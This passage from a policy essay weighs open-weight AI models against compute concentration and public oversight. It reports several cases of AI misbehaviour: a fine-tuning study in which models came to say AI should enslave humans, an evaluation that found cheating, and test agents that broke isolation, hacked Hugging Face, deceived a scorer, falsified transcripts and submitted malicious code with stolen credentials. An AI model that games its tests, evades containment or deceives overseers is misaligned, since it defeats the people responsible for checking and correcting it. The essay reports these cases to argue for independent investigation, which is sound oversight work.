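It also leaves out computing power, the omission that matters most here. AI researchers usually test an idea by training models, so the number of ideas they can test depends on their hardware. Suppose a person in a garage finds a given idea at a rate of 0.01 per year, and this rate rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments. Suppose also that a company gives each of its ten researchers ten times as much compute. In one year the company has a 63 per cent chance of finding the idea, while ten people in separate garages have a combined chance of about 10 per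 cent. The company keeps a large advantage even when everything else is public and only one idea is missing.

### What it costs to lead, and to follow

The most expensive training run of 2016 cost less than a million dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the record by July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 and that only the best-funded organisations could afford them.

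These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model, which accounts for a minority of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Over comparable 12-month periods, two Chinese companies that publish many of their models spent far less: Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12 per cent of it on final runs, and MiniMax spent $141 million, about 23 per cent of it on final runs.

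The total therefore includes a large amount spent on finding out what works. A company that learns this from a rival's publications, or by distilling the rival's models, can skip some of the experiments. If this saving were the main difference between leaders and followers, followers should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

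Their method also gives a rough price for one run. They divide the number of arithmetic operations by the number that a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These cost estimates assume that each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which training typically achieves 15 to 35 per cent, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, training Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would have cost about $13 million. Training GPT-5 would have cost about $150 million on the same assumptions, though the estimate of its operations is much more speculative. Both figures are probably too low, because the later stages of training, in which a model learns by trial and error, use chips less efficiently.

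A company can thus build models that trail the leaders' by spending a few hundred million dollars a year, which many governments and large firms could afford. Leading costs far more, and the cost is rising quickly. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover both developing models and running them for customers. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and about $2.7 billion on answering customers' requests.

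Compute therefore seems to have been the tighter limit on who leads. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Peter Gostev of the testing company Arena, who wrote that "any new capability breakthrough probably came from throwing more compute at it." That is one observer's judgement, and good ideas can still replace a lot of hardware. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), thanks to careful selection of its training data.

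The evidence doesn't fully separate the two bottlenecks. The leading companies have the most chips, but they also keep many of their methods secret, so nobody outside knows how much of their lead would remain if they published everything. New ideas also appear to take a great deal of computing power to develop, since most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

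### Who has the chips

Researchers compare different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so it measures useful capacity only roughly. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

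A company can rent out chips it owns or keep them in another country, so estimates of who owns chips, who uses them and where they are measure different things.

| Who or where | Share of the world's AI compute | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% (63% in early 2024) | Ownership, end of 2025 |
| Google alone | About 25% | Ownership, end of 2025 |
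| Meta alone | About 10% | Ownership, end of 2025 |
| The five AI developers with the most compute | Less than half | Use, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI alone | 10 to 15% | Use, end of 2025 |
| United States | 72% | Where chips sold since 2022 ended up |
| China | About 10% | Where chips sold since 2022 ended up, including Chinese-made ones |

The ownership share of the five large companies comes from Epoch AI, and the country shares come from its *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, which covers large clusters of chips as of May 2025, the United States' share is also about three-quarters, but China's is 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, have only marginal shares.

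Compute is therefore much less widely distributed than Bostrom assumed. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output but has nearly three-quarters of its AI compute, so the distribution of hardware does not even match the existing distribution of wealth. His narrower claim, that no single company was likely to control most of the world's computers, still holds, but five companies together own most of them, and their share has grown.

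Money does buy compute, as he expected, and the money need not be a company's own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from a rival, xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and the money it has raised at $141 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

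A young company can therefore reach the frontier without owning a large, expensive stock of chips, but it must persuade investors and cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, that it will repay them. Anthropic's main suppliers have been Amazon and Google, and Google also runs a competing laboratory. Access to compute still depends on established wealth, but more through investment and rental contracts than through ownership.

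Governments have also shown that they can control compute. American export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy and the equipment they can use to make their own. Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers have weakened the controls. By the end of 2025, they had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Despite the controls, Chinese developers have published models only a few months behind the best closed ones, so the rules limit the amount of computing China can do more than the capabilities of its best models.

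The five developers with the most compute still use less than half of the world's total. The rest serves other developers, open-weight models, advertising systems and scientific work. That share may shrink. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 per cent in the fifth. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because chipmakers may be unable to supply that much compute and companies may be unable to pay for it.

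### Can open models strengthen large companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness can make this concentration worse, first in a 2023 preprint, *Open (for Business)*, and then in *Nature* in 2024. Open-source software spread power partly because a programmer with an ordinary computer could build, change and run it. AI also requires data, people to label and check it, and above all computing power. *Open (for Business)* describes these as "costly resources currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

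In their *Nature* paper, Widder and colleagues accept that open models allow people to reuse and extend AI, and to examine it to some degree. But those who build on them often have to rent computers from the same large companies. Many also work with programming tools that those companies created, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. These companies can then easily adopt outsiders' improvements to the tools and recruit people who already know their systems. Companies also appeal to openness when they lobby against regulation. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that talk of openness often helps to increase it.

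Economics offers some support for this. Bostrom notes that a company can profit from giving away an idea if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that publishes a new way to reach buried ore can profit because its own mines become more valuable. Similarly, a cloud company gains when free models increase demand for its chips. Free products can also discourage competitors from developing their own. Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which donated innovations sometimes crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows.

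Meta's latest large release shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the sources for the weights, and recommends PyTorch for adapting them. But smaller companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten also run the model for customers, who can therefore switch hosts or stop using the cloud altogether. Meta has no cloud division, so it doesn't earn rental fees when outsiders run its models.

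The entrenchment argument also has to be judged against a world without open models, where customers would depend on a few companies for both the model and the hardware. Open weights remove the dependence for the model, so they probably reduce the large companies' power over people who only want to use AI.

Widder and colleagues' argument is much stronger for developers who want to compete at the frontier. Chinese companies have won a large share of open-model use through open releases, but China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The two American companies can put their larger income into more compute and stronger models, which attract more customers. Publishing weights helps a company enter the market, but it doesn't by itself pay for the hardware needed to take the lead.

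### Running, altering and building a model

People who say that open models spread power often mean that anyone can *run* one, and running a model costs far less than training it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. Meta adapted it to run on two Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights would take up 1,632 gigabytes, more than the machines' combined 1,024. At one byte per parameter, they take up 816 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

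Speed depends mainly on how many of the weights the computer must read for each token. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token, or 42 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Each Mac can read 1,200 gigabytes per second from memory. If the two machines take turns, each handling its own part of the model, they can produce at most about 29 tokens per second for one user. If they work simultaneously, they can produce at most twice that. Either speed is fast enough for a conversation. Using only the two machines, Meta had the model fix faults in a phone app and edit video.

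A small business or a university department could probably afford such a pair, though most people could not. Owners gain real independence from Meta, but they cannot serve a million customers or run ten thousand copies of the model on a problem. At that scale, whoever has more compute has the advantage. Anthropic spent more than half as much on answering customers in 2025 as it did on training and research.

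Altering a model takes more hardware than running one copy, but it can still be cheap. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Many of a model's weights are in large square tables. For a table with *d* rows and *d* columns, the method trains two narrow tables, with *d* × *s* numbers each, whose product has the same shape as the original. The developer trains 2*ds* numbers instead of *d*², which is 256 times fewer if *d* is 8,192 and *s* is 16. The computer must still hold the full model, so fine-tuning one as large as Muse Spark Open usually means renting a cluster for a while.

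Fine-tuning lets a hospital adapt a model to its own records, or a language community teach it unfamiliar words. Fine-tuning works best when the model already has most of the ability needed. It rarely makes a model much more capable, and it gives users no say in what the original developer builds next.

Building the next model therefore remains the most concentrated of these powers. The free agents that Zuckerberg promises would let many people use a strong model, but it would run on Meta's computers. In a commentary for the Lowy Institute, Brendan Luyt of Nanyang Technological University objects that Zuckerberg's 2026 essay treats "everyone" as a population to whom a company can simply supply access. Zuckerberg made a similar case in 2015 for subsidised Facebook access in developing countries, and Luyt argues that Facebook benefited most.

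AI that does research could make compute even more important. In Bostrom's model, *n* is the number of people, whom even a rich company can hire only slowly. AI agents have begun to do some of the same work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI also estimates that the AI memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

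If such agents can find new ideas, a company can increase *n* by buying chips. The case where a single insight is missing, which Bostrom thought would favour a small group, would then favour whoever has the most compute. If copies of one model keep having the same ideas, the advantage would be smaller than the number of agents suggests, because the formula assumes that researchers make discoveries independently.

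## Outside scrutiny of models and public oversight of their makers

Only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, so everyone else depends on being able to check those models and the companies' conduct. Researchers can test a model for faults that its developer missed or played down. Governments and the public can watch the developer and step in if it takes risks that other people will bear. Publishing weights helps a great deal with testing but much less with oversight of the company, which can publish one model and disclose nothing about the next.

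### Why outsiders might help safety more than capability

Bostrom opens his case for outside scrutiny with the objection that openness lets outside experts make a laboratory's system more powerful as well as safer. If they help equally with both, openness merely makes everything happen sooner.

He suspects outsiders would do more for safety, because they are less biased about it than the developers and perhaps more altruistic. He compares this to influenza research, where some virologists make flu viruses more transmissible to study them. Epidemiologists, who know the field but don't do that work, were debating with them whether it should continue.

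Openness shifts the balance of work towards safety only if outsiders devote a larger share of their effort to safety than the laboratory does. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory puts in 100 units of effort a year, 5 of them on safety, and openness attracts another 50 units from outside, 10 of them on safety. Safety work triples, from 5 to 15, while capability work grows by about 40 per cent, from 95 to 135. If the laboratory were unusually careful and already spent 40 units on safety, the same outsiders would raise safety work by a quarter, to 50, and capability work by two-thirds, from 60 to 100. Bostrom acknowledges that openness would reduce the emphasis on safety for such a group. He adds in a note that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally careful whether or not they are, so they could easily use this exception as an excuse for secrecy.

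Outsiders may also not be altruistic. Volunteers may prefer improving performance to working on safety because it is more fun or shows off their skill better. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered people, in which case new contributors would speed up capability more than safety. Bostrom mentions both possibilities, and his argument is best read as a reasonable guess about who will contribute and what they will work on.

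### How far the Linux analogy holds

Zuckerberg argued more simply in his 2024 letter that open-source AI should be safer because the systems are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized", and that open-source software had been more secure for the same reason. Meta's 2026 essay adds that more people can find and fix weaknesses in such software, and that users can easily move to the newest and safest version.

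A programmer can read Linux's source code, find faulty lines and propose a correction. The maintainers check it and add it to the official version, and users install the update. But somebody still has to look for the flaws, and publishing the code doesn't ensure that they will be found. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source software that protected much of the web's traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years.

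Every stage is harder with an AI model. Nobody can read the weights of Muse Spark Open to find where it learned to give bad medical advice, so people have to study the model by experiment. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained the model on it, and developers usually withhold the data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Developers can publish the data, though, as a public consortium in Switzerland did when it released the weights, data and training code of a national model it had trained on public supercomputers.

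Outsiders who find a fault in a model often cannot trace its cause without the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, because civil society, regulators and researchers can check a developer's claims about a model's capabilities and safety. But it concedes that the weights alone are not enough to reproduce the training. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in scientific research, similarly warns that scientists who switch to open-weight models are not necessarily practising open science.

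Repairing a model also differs from repairing software. A programmer can correct a few lines of Linux and leave the rest as it was, but a developer who wants to correct a model normally has to train it further, which may also change behaviour that was fine before. The correction must then reach the model's copies, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that nobody can guarantee that all of them get safety updates.

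Nobody can force people to update Linux either, but most have a good reason to, because a security flaw endangers their own machines. Some faults in models also give users a reason to update. A hospital, for example, will replace a model that misreads test results. But if an update adds a safeguard against helping with crime, someone who wants that help will keep the old copy. The analogy with Linux therefore works fairly well for faults that hurt the user, but badly for safeguards that protect other people from the user.

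### What researchers do with downloaded weights

A customer of a closed model sends it text and gets text back, but someone with the weights can also watch the calculation in between. A language model processes its input in layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into new ones. Researchers can record these lists and look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. They can then alter a pattern and see whether the answer changes. They call this work interpretability.

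In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers did not need GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model on the company's computers.

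To find out what had changed inside a model, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect a few months later in a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, by training nine very small additions to its weights. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad answers. When they removed it, most of the bad behaviour went away, even in versions they had fine-tuned on different material. OpenAI's researchers found a comparable pattern in GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company could repeat their measurements.

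Interpretability can also distinguish failures that look identical from outside. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) investigates why language models miscount characters. It uses twelve models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, half with only basic training and half trained further to follow instructions. It concludes that the models encode the relevant information in early layers and suppress it in later ones. A customer who saw only the wrong answer would probably conclude that the model had never worked out the right one.

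All twelve of those models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the experiments ran on a single graphics card. Hardware limits this research more than the supply of weights does. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which compares the internal representations of seven models at five layers, had to use open weights. It used the largest recent model from each family that would fit on one A100, a data-centre chip, because that was the largest chip the team had. The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters. Muse Spark Open is about 30 times that size, so publishing its weights mainly helps researchers with far more computing power than a typical university group. Others have to study smaller models, and their findings may not carry over to large ones.

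Safety research on small open models sometimes carries over to large closed ones, which makes the small models useful even to people who worry mainly about the large ones. *Position* (2025) proposes that the law should require leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their closed models. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used relatives of Llama to develop ways to attack models in tests, defend them against manipulation or interpret them. Several of these methods later worked on closed frontier models.

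CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) compares more than 250 publications that needed access to a model's weights with more than 130 that used closed models. The open models supported a more varied range of research. CSET chose the first group of publications because they needed weights, so the counts do not show what share of all AI research depends on access to weights.

Safety researchers rarely need the best model. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* rates safety papers by how much they depend on advanced AI, and finds that the share that depended on frontier models was 6.5 per cent in 2023 and 1.9 per cent in 2025. An open model that trails by some months is evidently good enough for most of the field. The frontier-dependent share was higher in the most-cited quarter of papers, at 7.3 per cent compared with 2.7 per cent.

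Another advantage of downloaded weights is that they stay the same. Their developer cannot recall them, so researchers can still check earlier findings about the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examines research on language processing, where nearly half of the papers since 2023 have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 per cent of those papers relied on at least one version that its owner had since marked as obsolete. A third used a model that its owner had since shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service.

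Even while a closed model is available, outsiders may know too little about it to interpret their results. A company can change the model behind its interface or add instructions that customers do not see. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions rest on assumptions that researchers can justify only with information currently available for open-weight models.

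Open weights clearly allow outsiders to do safety research they could not do otherwise. There is much less evidence for Bostrom's further claim that outsiders help safety *more* than capability. *Position* reports about 15,800 citations of the original Llama paper and about 60 safety studies. The two figures measure different things, and the second is only a minimum, but they suggest that most people who built on Llama were not working on AI safety.

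### What companies show to selected outsiders

The owner of a closed model can also let chosen outsiders examine it. METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses whether AI systems could become dangerous, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the evaluators used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. This helped them conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose in tests, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions to help METR judge whether its results might be misleading.

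In the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

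About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible test problems and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions. Outside investigators from METR improved on that account, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention, because a company that believed the first explanation might guard its answers more closely but keep setting impossible problems.

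OpenAI was generous in some ways. It originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set. It also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, though METR took no payment.

But OpenAI also set limits. The seven questions it agreed with METR did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although the agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from cases it marks in the text, these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits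 that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and cuts.

The investigators could not run the model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. They therefore could not test, for example, whether the agents would still have cheated if the problems had been solvable. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading, and the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, which had played a small part in the incident. The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer.

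Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, raised several of these points. One argued that nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI could edit the text and decide whether to invite METR again. That reader wanted such investigations to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American air-accident investigators have. Another quoted a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The AI that summarised the episode for METR did not plainly describe this as malicious and deceptive.

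These objections show how weak METR's position was, but its findings still have some value. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside analysis. Without the outside analysis, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how its agents reasoned.

Open weights would have let any well-equipped laboratory rerun the model under different conditions, which METR could not do. But they would not have provided a record of what 1,200 agents did in July or access to staff who could answer questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so even a company that published every finished product would have kept this one private. Zuckerberg says the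 most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Outsiders can examine such models only if the owner agrees or the law requires it.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind routinely and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

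### Openness about plans, and the prospect of nationalisation

METR's requests concern what companies do, and Bostrom thought openness about this would help oversight most. Source code may show an expert how a system works, but it does not show a government what the system's successor will be able to do next year, or what the company intends to use it for. Openness about capabilities gives others time to prepare. It should also make forecasts of the risks more accurate, and so bring more money into safety research when it is most needed. If developers are open about their goals, people can support the projects whose aims they share. Rivals who expect to benefit from another laboratory's success have less reason to compromise on safety to beat it.

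It is less clear who should receive this information. Bostrom imagines technocrats who would brief only selected experts, because they fear a heated public argument like the one over genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that the decisions are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders. In a note, Bostrom suggests that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate. METR has begun to do some of this monitoring, but only at companies that invite it.

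Openness about capabilities and openness about code have opposite effects on whether a government takes over AI development. If a laboratory reveals how capable its systems are, nationalisation becomes more likely because officials can see when and where they would need to intervene to keep control. If laboratories publish their science and code, many groups in many countries can build similar systems, so seizing one laboratory would give a government little that others did not already have. Bostrom adds that a culture of openness might make researchers more hostile to government control. He does not say whether nationalisation would be good or bad overall, since that depends partly on who would otherwise control advanced AI.

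The concentration of computing power weakens the second half of this argument. A government that took over a leading company today would acquire its data centres, or its contracts to use them, as well as its unpublished models. Publication cannot distribute the data centres or contracts. Since nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, the American government could still seize a great deal even if every laboratory published its code.

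### What developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have measured how open companies are about their own conduct. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, including the sources of the training data, the computing power used to build the model, how the company tested for risks and how people use the finished product. A company gets credit for disclosing enough about an item, even if the facts are unflattering.

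The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025. The researchers had revised the items and raised the standard for several, which must account for part of the general fall. But IBM and Writer improved their scores considerably under the new rules. Only 30 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

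Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows the five open-weight developers ahead of the eight closed ones overall and in every broad category, but two companies account for that lead. IBM scored 95 and the Israeli company AI21 Labs scored 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The published figures imply an average of 50 for the open developers and about 35 for the closed ones. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have mattered most to the wider world, average 30, which is below the closed developers' average.

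A company's customers seem to matter more to its transparency score than its release policy does. The top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Writer, whose flagship model is closed, scored more than twice as high as Meta. Wan and colleagues think scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency, and they do not expect market pressure to make companies disclose the missing facts about training data, computing power or the effects of use. They suggest governments may have to require disclosure.

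Several American states have started to do so, beginning with California's SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) outlines New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers |
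| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar disclosure duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and limit the most serious risks from its models. All three laws therefore require roughly the openness about plans, dangers and failures that Bostrom recommended, but let companies keep their code and weights secret. California's law also covers models that never go on sale. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, though the public may never see these summaries.

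The Illinois audits go furthest, because the other duties mostly rely on companies to describe themselves. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that much will depend on details such as whether the auditor can choose the questions, run the models and publish the answers without the company's consent.

The laws may also miss many of the most widely used open models. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 per cent of that computing power to train Kimi K2.5. A developer that follows the leaders with less computing power can come close to their capabilities while staying under the threshold, and an American state would struggle to enforce its rules against a company in China. Outsiders can test such a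 company's models freely but have little right to know how it made them.

### Unfinished models for the government

In Meta's 2026 essay, Zuckerberg suggests that leading laboratories should give the government "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a model's weights saved during training) and lend it technical staff. The government could then use the unfinished model to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before the finished model is released. Zuckerberg prefers this to a fixed review after training, which he fears would delay American releases and let foreign competitors get ahead.

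The proposal would tell officials early what is coming, as Bostrom wanted, and give them a working copy to test. An early copy may mislead them, because a model can gain important abilities late in training. The proposal also would not let the government stop a release. If officials learned that a model was dangerous, they could patch what they had time to patch, but the company could still publish it on schedule.

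This plan would widen only one government's oversight. Universities, journalists, foreign governments and the public would learn nothing new unless American officials chose to tell them. The government would also gain power. Zuckerberg accepts that it might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, and in the same essay he warns that an imbalance between government and citizens could end in tyranny. He answers that people would get the finished models without delay. By Bostrom's reasoning, though, the plan would make nationalisation easier, because officials would know which laboratory was ahead and would already have its weights. The plan also has a single recipient, whereas Davidson and colleagues recommended several independent ones.

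Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he urges other companies to adopt similar rules. The directors may sometimes restrain him, but he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace them. He also does not promise in the essay that the directors will publish their reviews.

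## What released weights add for people who intend harm

Before a company publishes a model's weights, someone has to judge how much they would help a criminal or a terrorist. The useful measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and information allow. Showing that the model can answer a dangerous question isn't enough, because the answer may already be in a library.

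Zuckerberg applied this test in 2024 when he compared models with search engines, reasoning that models learn from information already on the internet. The comparison works for a model that only repeats facts, but not for one that can do things a search engine cannot, such as explain why an experiment failed or write and run a program.

How much risk a new open model appears to add depends on whether an analyst compares it with a search engine, with closed models that anyone can pay to use, or with the open models already in circulation. The last baseline changes with every release. If each new model made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, ten releases would multiply the original chance of success by about 2.6, even though each increase would look small.

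### The framework and the government's verdict

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, did much to make marginal risk the standard test. Earlier studies had often shown that a model could help with something harmful, but not that its help added to what people could already find elsewhere. In 2023, for example, Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to use a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Some volunteers got much of the information they wanted, but no comparison group tried the same task with only the internet.

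Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would attack whom and how, then establishes how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Judged against these steps, earlier research on misuse was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk in most areas, they found.

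Fake sexual images of real people, one of the harms they discuss, show how the steps work. The threat is that someone with no special skill downloads an image model and uses it to humiliate or blackmail a classmate or former partner. The problem is older than these models. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. At that time, though, making a convincing fake usually took some skill and many pictures of the victim. Existing defences mostly target distribution. Since May 2026, American law has required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this does not stop anyone from making them at home.

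The evidence of added harm is strong for images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month of 2023. It assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. It reported that offenders favoured openly available software such as the image model Stable Diffusion, which runs on a home computer, where no company can filter the requests.

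Closed models can do similar damage if their owners allow it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026. But xAI was able to restrict the tool after the public outcry. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 in late 2022, but many users stayed with the earlier version. The main uncertainty is how many images people make and never post. Even so, open weights clearly add to this harm, and later precautions do little about the copies already in use.

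The United States government also adopted marginal risk as its test. As CSET explains, an executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones.

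The NTIA therefore advised against restrictions for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks grew. Its case for leaving open models alone depended on this monitoring. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. CAISI has since done some of the testing the NTIA had in mind.

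### Comparing AI with a web search

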